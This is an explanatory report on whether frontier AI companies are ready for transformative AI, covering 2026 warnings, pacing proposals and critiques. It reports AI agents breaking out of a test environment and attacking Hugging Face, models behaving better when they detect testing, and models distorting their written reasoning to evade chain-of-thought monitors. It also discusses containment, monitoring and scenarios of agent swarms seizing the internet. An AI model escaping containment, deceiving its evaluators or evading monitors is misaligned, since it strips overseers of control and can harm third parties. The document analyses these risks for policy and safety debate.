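# Are Frontier AI Companies Preparing Adequately for Transformative AI?

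## What the warnings say and what being prepared would mean

Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write, code and reason across many subjects, and they increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. During 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that safety work was falling behind the systems they were building, and some called for slower development, but the companies kept building. Observers disagree about whether the warnings are right, whether they are good for business, whether they focus on the wrong danger, and whether the companies have acted on them.

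### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doing most research and most skilled work. This definition is based on AI's effects, but the people building the systems usually define their target by its abilities, and some require more than others. OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with every cognitive capability of the brain. He thinks AGI is "probably only a few short years away", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

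In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

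A system could pass OpenAI's test and fail the other two. When judging preparation, a system's effect matters more than its label, because AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human capability. As OpenAI's chief scientist pointed out in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), it only has to surpass enough of them.

Which companies count as "frontier" is partly a matter of convention. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that a standards body set threshold scores on a group of tests and raise them as the technology improves. Any organisation with a model above the threshold would be a "Frontier Lab". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a threshold based on computing power. The same few companies would probably exceed both thresholds.

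Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, so that progress speeds up further progress. It comes in degrees, which causes confusion. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting to happen across the industry. Two months later, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These statements are consistent if the first refers to AI that speeds up human researchers and the second to AI that runs most of the research itself.

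Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July shows that alignment can succeed only in part. A group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but they also did many things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

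### The warnings, in order

Public warnings of this kind predate 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter, signed by Elon Musk, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

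The main statements of 2026 are these:

- 26 January: in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubted that humanity's social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.
- 4 June: Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounted.
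- June: in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that even the governments now willing to act were at least a year behind the technology.
- 14 July: Hassabis warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making the risks worse, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).
- 28 July: employees of several frontier companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
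- 6 September: Pachocki wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to go on at full speed for much longer.
- 12 September: in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safeguards can keep up.
- The following days: Altman and Musk responded favorably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted, and Hassabis also backed the call.
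- 23 September: at the UN Security Council Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Altman that "we could lose control of the future to AI", in the account of ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
- November: in his second pacing essay Amodei outlined legislation to slow the frontier, while rejecting a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Half of these entries come from Anthropic or from Amodei personally, so the warnings have fewer independent sources than the September headlines suggested. The employees' letter has the broadest support. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the number at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both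 endorsed the text. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and left the decision about whether to do so for later.

The warnings have also changed in content since 2023. The one-sentence statement was about a risk that deserved attention at some point, while Pachocki's claim is about the state of the labs' own work in September 2026, so it is much easier to check.

### Who is unprepared

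"Unprepared" can describe a single company, the industry, or everyone outside it. A company's safeguards may be too weak for its own models. The industry can be unprepared even if its best company is careful, because the least careful developer may do the damage and because competition limits how long any developer can wait. Outside the industry, governments may lack the necessary laws or expertise, and societies may lack a plan for what happens to jobs and political power.

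Most of the statements above concern one or two of these parties. Amodei's January and June essays are largely about governments and society, while at the UN he spoke mainly about the industry. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic believes it has the industry's best record of preventing these risks, but that managing them is "bigger than any one company". Citing him as admitting that Anthropic is unprepared would overstate what he said. He has not exempted the company either, since he acknowledged in his September essay that it had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe.

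Pachocki wrote in his essay that he is concerned that "no one is prepared" for what will follow if machines keep getting smarter this quickly. "No one" covers all three parties, including OpenAI. He goes on to describe what OpenAI will do by itself (technical research, defensive systems, holding back further scaling where needed) before concluding that broader interventions are required. His closing claim is narrower. He wrote that no lab "has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This claim is only about companies, and it is limited to scaling at maximum speed for much longer, so someone could accept it and still think that today's models are safe enough to use.

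When Miles Brundage left his post as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added, in remarks quoted in *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024), that whether they were on track to be ready was a different question. He did not expect OpenAI's leadership to find the first claim controversial. A company can be unready today and still be preparing adequately if its safeguards are improving fast enough to be in place when it needs them, so the dispute depends heavily on the pace of AI progress.

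### What preparation consists of

The companies have no common checklist, but six things recur in what their leaders have written.

- Alignment. The hard part is getting good conduct to carry over to situations that a model never met in training. Pachocki also wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them.
- Monitoring. Nobody has a theory that predicts how a trained model will behave, so developers have to watch. OpenAI's main bet is chain-of-thought monitoring: reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to detect bad intentions. Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves.
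- Containment and security. A developer has to keep its agents inside the environments where it tests them, which OpenAI failed to do in July. It also has to keep thieves away from the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run it.
- Internal decision rules. A safety framework is a company's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contains a minimum standard for the far end of the scale: no one should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly.
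- Outside checks. These range from risk reports, in which a company publishes its own account of its models' risks and how it handles them, to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
- Plans for economic and political effects. Amodei suggested better tracking of job losses, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and long-term income support if demand for labor falls for good. He also worried about governments using automated armies and mass surveillance against their own citizens. Pachocki's version of the political worry is a few people with a large computer doing what once took thousands of experts.

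A company can do much about the first four on its own. Outside checks must be done by someone independent, and a company can at most fund or lobby for the economic measures, since only governments can tax and legislate. The US government has so far also left much of the rest to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

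The technical safeguards back one another up. Poor alignment does less harm if a monitor catches the bad action in time, and a monitor's mistakes do less harm if the agent cannot reach the internet. So a weakness in one safeguard does not by itself show that a company is unprepared. But Pachocki reports that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and better at manipulating their own written reasoning. A model good at both could defeat the container and the monitor together. What counts as adequate therefore depends on how capable the models are. Safeguards that were ample for the models of 2024 may be useless against those of 2027, so a company that only maintains its safeguards while its models improve becomes less prepared.

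### Truth, sincerity and remedy

It is easy to confuse three questions about the warnings: whether they are true, whether the people who issue them believe them, and whether, if true, they justify the proposed remedies.

The first depends on how fast AI is improving and how well the safeguards work, not on the speaker's motives. A company that profits from sounding the alarm may still be right. Some of the warnings also come from people outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Trump, on the other hand, has called fears about AI a "hoax".

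ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the week or so after their leaders first called for pacing. A skeptic can take this as a sign that the leaders did not mean it, while a more sympathetic reader will say that stopping alone would put either company at too great a disadvantage. The releases may bear on the leaders' sincerity, but they are not evidence about whether chain-of-thought monitoring works.

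Remedies have to be justified separately from warnings, and several people have accepted a warning while disputing what to do about it, or the reverse. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. At the Security Council, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company leaders were right and called for a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global governance, as ABC News reported.

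Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he now writes that the pause proposed that year made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He supports slowing down in 2026 because he thinks there is now something useful to do with the extra time.

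## The case that safety work is falling behind

Many people at the frontier companies, and several senior scientists outside them, think that developers cannot be sure how their systems will behave and that the systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to check them. They also think competition keeps any one company from solving the problem by slowing down.

### Why safety depends on testing

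Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat one simple optimization step using an enormous amount of computing power, which produces a system whose inner rules nobody wrote. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot explain its behavior as a whole. Even OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

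Researchers have no theory that predicts how an AI model's training will generalize, or carry over to new situations. A structural engineer, by contrast, can use a theory of loads and materials to work out whether an unbuilt bridge will hold. Pachocki thinks researchers probably will not develop a comparable theory for AI soon without help from more powerful AI. The lack of one matters more as models become more capable, because people give them work that is less like their training.

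Alignment training does not avoid this problem. One common method rewards a model for behavior that fits written principles. Pachocki finds it very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Another method draws on the good behavior in a model's training text, for example by encouraging the model to take on a well-behaved character. This method can fail when developers later train the model to reach very hard goals, because the model can learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

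That leaves testing, which many industries rely on. Drug companies, for example, run trials because they cannot predict from theory what a new compound will do to every patient. But unlike a drug, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. This is why OpenAI relied so heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If training rewards only the result and leaves the written reasoning alone, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train that reasoning to look good. Pachocki now reports that the company can rely on this method less and less.

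His conclusion that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer depends on that last step. Someone could accept everything he says about grown systems and missing theories and still favor full speed if the tests worked. He doesn't think the tests are beyond repair. He hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with reading its internal activity, and he says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he worries that alignment, even if it improves, may not stay far enough ahead of intelligence.

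Pachocki does not say how long "much longer" is. He expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that he does not describe. He is better placed than almost anyone to know, but outsiders cannot check this part of his argument from the essay.

### Faster models and a growing backlog

Amodei came to a similar view by different reasoning. His September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with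 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He offers this as a worry and shows no calculation for it, but the dates are specific enough for readers to check by September 2027. The argument is strongest when the two reasons are combined. The incident is evidence that serious misalignment already exists, and faster progress leaves less time before the same fault becomes dangerous. If progress were slow, developers would have years to correct what went wrong at Hugging Face.

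Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do cheat and deceive, so researchers can now study those faults directly and test remedies. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that time, he proposes evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then among governments.

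If better models make better subjects for safety research, the models of 2028 will be better subjects still, and a developer could use this answer to put off slowing down again. Amodei can resist this objection only if critical capabilities are close, as his worry about the botnet implies. Others who share his fears doubt that a year or two is enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) said in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

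An example with hypothetical figures shows why the pace of new models matters so much to people who hold this view. Suppose each model needs four months of safeguard work, and one team handles the models one at a time. If a new model arrives every six months, the team finishes each time with two months to spare. If one arrives every three months, the team falls another month behind with each model, and after a year it is four months behind.

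| Gap between models | Models in a year | Safeguard work required | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 8 months | none |
| 4 months | 3 | 12 months | none |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 months | 4 months |

In this example the team falls behind because the models arrive sooner, not because it becomes slower or more careless. A modest slowdown, from a new model every three months to one every four, stops the backlog from growing. This fits Amodei's remark that progress would still seem fast under pacing.

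The result depends on each model needing the same amount of work. If more capable models are harder to check, as Pachocki believes, and each needs half a month more than the one before, the backlog after a year is seven months instead of four. If AI tools cut the work to three months per model, there is no backlog. So the case for slowing down depends partly on safety work speeding up less than the rest of AI research.

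Some employees describe the real situation in similar terms. Micah Carroll works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI. In a comment on the employees' July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, he said that at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks. He feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up.

### If AI takes over AI research

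In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked how far the speed-up could go. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the field behind today's AI. They also include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and Meta vice president. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*. Pachocki, Clark and Song had also signed the employees' letter, so the paper and the letter are not fully independent.

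The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean recursive self-improvement fast enough to fit years of progress into months or less. Each improved system in effect enlarges the research workforce that builds the next one. The authors focus on software because developers can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the computing power that a single frontier developer already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

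Good ideas get harder to find, so adding researchers does not necessarily speed up progress. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is below 1, each round of improvement yields too little extra research to keep up the pace, and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Ho and Whitfill estimate from past progress in three subfields of AI that r is between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

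Those are large conditions. The calculation takes full automation for granted and sets aside every obstacle except diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss the others at length:

- Computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
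- Data. AI can practice on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer quickly, but in subjects such as biology it may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.
- Tasks that resist automation. There is no good evidence about which these will be or how much they would hold up the rest.
- Time. A single training run can take three months or more.

The authors call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They say the gains from automation are still below the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. On some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able by mid-2028 to carry out AI research projects that take people months.

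They warn that society could have too little time to adapt, that people could lose control of the systems, and that a modest lead could give one state or company power that nobody else can check. The loss of control bears most directly on Pachocki's argument. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to correct them, and a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. The authors grant that AI could speed up safety research too. But Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster but hard to measure whether a model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching, so automation may help safety work less than it helps other AI research.

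"Relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared", the authors conclude. They address their recommendations to governments:

- Find out what is happening. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they supervise AI that works on AI. Independent auditors could examine these systems before staff start using them.
- Develop ways to slow or steer it. These include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, the means to pause particular research jobs in a data center, and tools for verifying that companies and countries keep to an agreement.
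- Prepare for the effects, for example with emergency plans for a loss of control or sudden unemployment, and better medical defenses against engineered viruses.

Alan Chan and his co-authors put information first because companies use new models internally before anyone outside sees them, and existing reporting rules cover that period poorly. Chan, the lead author, told reporters that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The authors want governments to prepare in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They also warn that a government could abuse badly written powers by slowing every company except one it favored.

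### Why no company slows down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* explains why the labs have not slowed down. The letter, whose 1,171 signatories include the heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". So it calls for tools that would let everyone slow down together.

In the backlog example, the pressure comes from rivals. A company that waits four months for each model's safeguards releases three models in a year, while a rival that does not wait releases four. Pachocki describes the same pressure at OpenAI. The company aims its research at recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he does not imply that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate that research.

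This is a collective-action problem because each company would accept a slower pace if all the others did, but none gains by slowing alone. The table illustrates this with two companies. The risks come from an example about two countries by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Each side puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it races alone, 60% if only its rival races, and 10% if neither does. The other numbers are assumptions for illustration. Each company values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 60, a shared one at 80 and extinction at 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Company A's result comes first in each cell.

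| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 72, 72 | 24, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

If B races, A does better by racing too (37 versus 24). If B slows, A does better by slowing (72 versus 50). Both companies racing and both slowing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

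Lower estimates of the danger produce a harder problem. Suppose each company puts the risk at 15% if it races alone and 25% if its rival does. Racing alone is then worth 85, more than the 72 from slowing together, so each company races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 65 instead of 72. The letter is compatible with either version, but the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, the companies mainly need assurance that their rivals are slowing too, while in a prisoner's dilemma they need penalties for companies that don't slow down.

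Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume the harder of the two games. If everyone assumes rivals will race, everyone races, and the prediction comes true. He also raises a possibility worse than either game, in which a developer who does not believe in the danger races regardless and does not want an agreement.

In the table, slowing together beats racing alone only if it brings the risk below 37.5%. If the companies slowed but learned little about alignment, the risk would stay near 50% and they would lose their reason to cooperate. The case for pacing therefore depends as much on the answer to Amodei's question about the extra time as on the competition.

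A company with a lead can use it for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but the leads are short. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The year or two that Amodei would like is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as a six-week delay. No company has a lead that long, so on his own account most of the time would have to come from coordination.

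### The need for capable AI in defense

The people making this case also see a danger in slowing too much. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he knows for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI. He thinks defenders now have a narrow window to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. Later, he expects to need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. If careful companies slowed down while others did not, the best defensive tools might arrive after the attacks. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Carlsmith shares that concern and also fears that international limits on AI would concentrate control over it in too few hands.

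The argument from defense applies only to aligned AI. A more capable defender with the faults of the Hugging Face agents would itself be a threat. The need for defense also depends on attackers' tools, and if the whole frontier slows, the best of these will improve more slowly too, except for those from developers outside the agreement. Pachocki himself writes that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

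Faster AI progress also helps defenders more against some threats than others. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI, so better models may help both sides about equally. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Defenders against a virus may therefore benefit more from a few extra months to prepare than from a smarter model.

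## The case that the companies' response falls short

Some of the companies' harshest critics accept nearly all of the warnings but object to how the companies respond to them. They argue that a developer who thinks its technology might kill everyone should not be building the next version, and that a handful of executives have no right to choose the pace of AI for everyone else. They also doubt that even the most careful company is careful enough. Some conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until there is good evidence that it is safe.

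### Building what you warn about

The charge of inconsistency dates back to 2023, when Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, organised the letter asking for a six-month pause. After the six months, he told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". His colleague Anthony Aguirre was more critical, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies acknowledged massive risks but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down.

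The companies have since answered part of that complaint. Amodei has proposed specific steps, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. Critics in 2026 therefore mostly argue that the response is too small for the danger. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon's views. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) replied in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that if Amodei truly agreed, he would halt his company's most advanced research, particularly any work on agents that can build their own successors.

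The company says that its technology has a serious chance of killing everyone. The argument is that nobody may impose such a risk on other people for profit, so the company should stop unless stopping would leave everyone in more danger.

Most of the dispute is about that exception, and the companies say it applies to them. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The reason, according to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's June proposal, is that a lab that stops alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. Someone who believes this can keep building while asking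 for a joint slowdown without contradiction, so the charge of hypocrisy is premature.

But competition excuses some companies less than others. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay, and a leader can slow down somewhat without dropping out. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, which he does not believe of Altman or Musk, but he observes that Amodei's concern was not strong enough to delay the company's stock listing. Olson adds that over the past year both Anthropic and OpenAI have, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information, which makes the models harder to monitor. A company could blame competition for that too, so any company that relies on this excuse ought to say what it would refuse to do even if a rival did it.

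Olson also thinks that stopping would cost less than the companies fear. She argues that much of AI's untapped value lies in helping businesses use existing technology, and that Anthropic could make good money doing that. She cites OpenAI's 80% price cut on its small Luna model in July, but this evidence is ambiguous. It suggests that customers want cheap models, but also that selling them may not be very profitable. As a precedent for stopping, she cites the voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments that leading biologists called for in 1974. It shows that researchers can decide to stop dangerous work, but the biologists called for a halt across their field, so the example supports a joint pause better than a halt by one company.

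### The Race to the Top

Amodei gave his fullest reply in November. He thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, so a careful company can make the whole industry's models safer as well as its own. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to adopt similar practices. Its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the technology.

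Amodei gives the most detail about recruiting. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

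Amodei names no company or practice in this account, so outsiders cannot check how often it happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Embedded evaluators are a better-documented case of a practice spreading between companies. *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic committed itself to them on 12 September and that Altman promised soon afterwards that OpenAI would offer the same employee-level access. The accord that six companies signed with Trump later that month recommended similar steps. So at least one practice spread quickly. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and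 Altman may have been responding to that as much as to Anthropic's example. Hosting evaluators also demands much less of a company than slowing down, so a delay in training would be a harder test of whether companies follow one another's example.

Pressure from customers is weaker than pressure from recruits. A business has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its data safe and follows its instructions, but much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a worldwide disaster, because everyone else would share the benefit. None of these pressures is likely to affect a Chinese lab that hires and sells in a different market. This matters because Amodei's case against pausing relies partly on the danger that authoritarian states will build the technology first.

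Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy, because it works better for the leading company but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

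It therefore matters how much the mechanism depends on a company being in the lead. Amodei says in a footnote that it still works for a company that is not in the lead, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race to the top from second or joint first place. On the argument's own terms, that seems right, because a company probably has to be near the frontier to attract researchers and influence rivals, but it does not have to push the frontier forward. To justify leading, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, and he offers no estimate of either.

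Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". He grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems of today's systems, but denies that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He says Amodei asserts that they will be, without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, every company could match Anthropic, as the strategy intends, and the result could still be disaster. But matching Anthropic would be very valuable if Amodei is right that good choices can make the risks very small. They disagree about how hard alignment is, and their views of corporate behavior can't settle that question.

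### Would stopping only help the less careful?

Amodei could concede that the Race to the Top is weak and still argue that Anthropic should stay in the race because others would go ahead without it, as he said in his January essay, and might be more reckless. In Joe Carlsmith's illustrative figures, the risk of extinction is 60% if only the rival races, 50% if only the company does and 10% if neither does. If both would have equal chances of finishing first, the company's staying in the race lowers the risk from 60% to 55%.

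Now suppose that stopping might persuade the rival to stop too. If the chance of that is 10%, the risk after stopping falls to 55%, the same as racing, and any higher chance makes stopping safer. But the company might also get an agreement while it keeps racing. If the chance of that is 20%, the risk from racing falls to 46%, and stopping is safer only if it has more than a 28% chance of persuading the rival.

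| Chance that the rival also stops | Risk if the company stops |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 35% |

These invented numbers illustrate a difficulty for Amodei. The Race to the Top loses much of its point unless other companies follow Anthropic's example. But if they do follow it, a halt might influence them too. He can reply that rivals copy practices more readily when they require little sacrifice, and that a company that stopped would soon lose the staff and customers that give it influence. That reply is plausible, but it means that the Race to the Top will be weakest at spreading a slowdown, which Amodei now considers essential.

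### Who should set the pace

Even if Amodei is honest and his strategy works, he and a few other executives would still be deciding how much risk everyone else has to bear. The public did not choose these executives and cannot remove them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI causes a mass extinction this decade above 10%, 华尔街见闻 reported.

Tegmark made a similar point in February 2026, during a dispute over military AI, when he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy. He was discussing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the same reasoning applies to the pace of development. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) included a blunter version, that "we cannot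 let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

Karpf argues from incentives. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and he doubts that evaluators will restrain it unless the law backs them.

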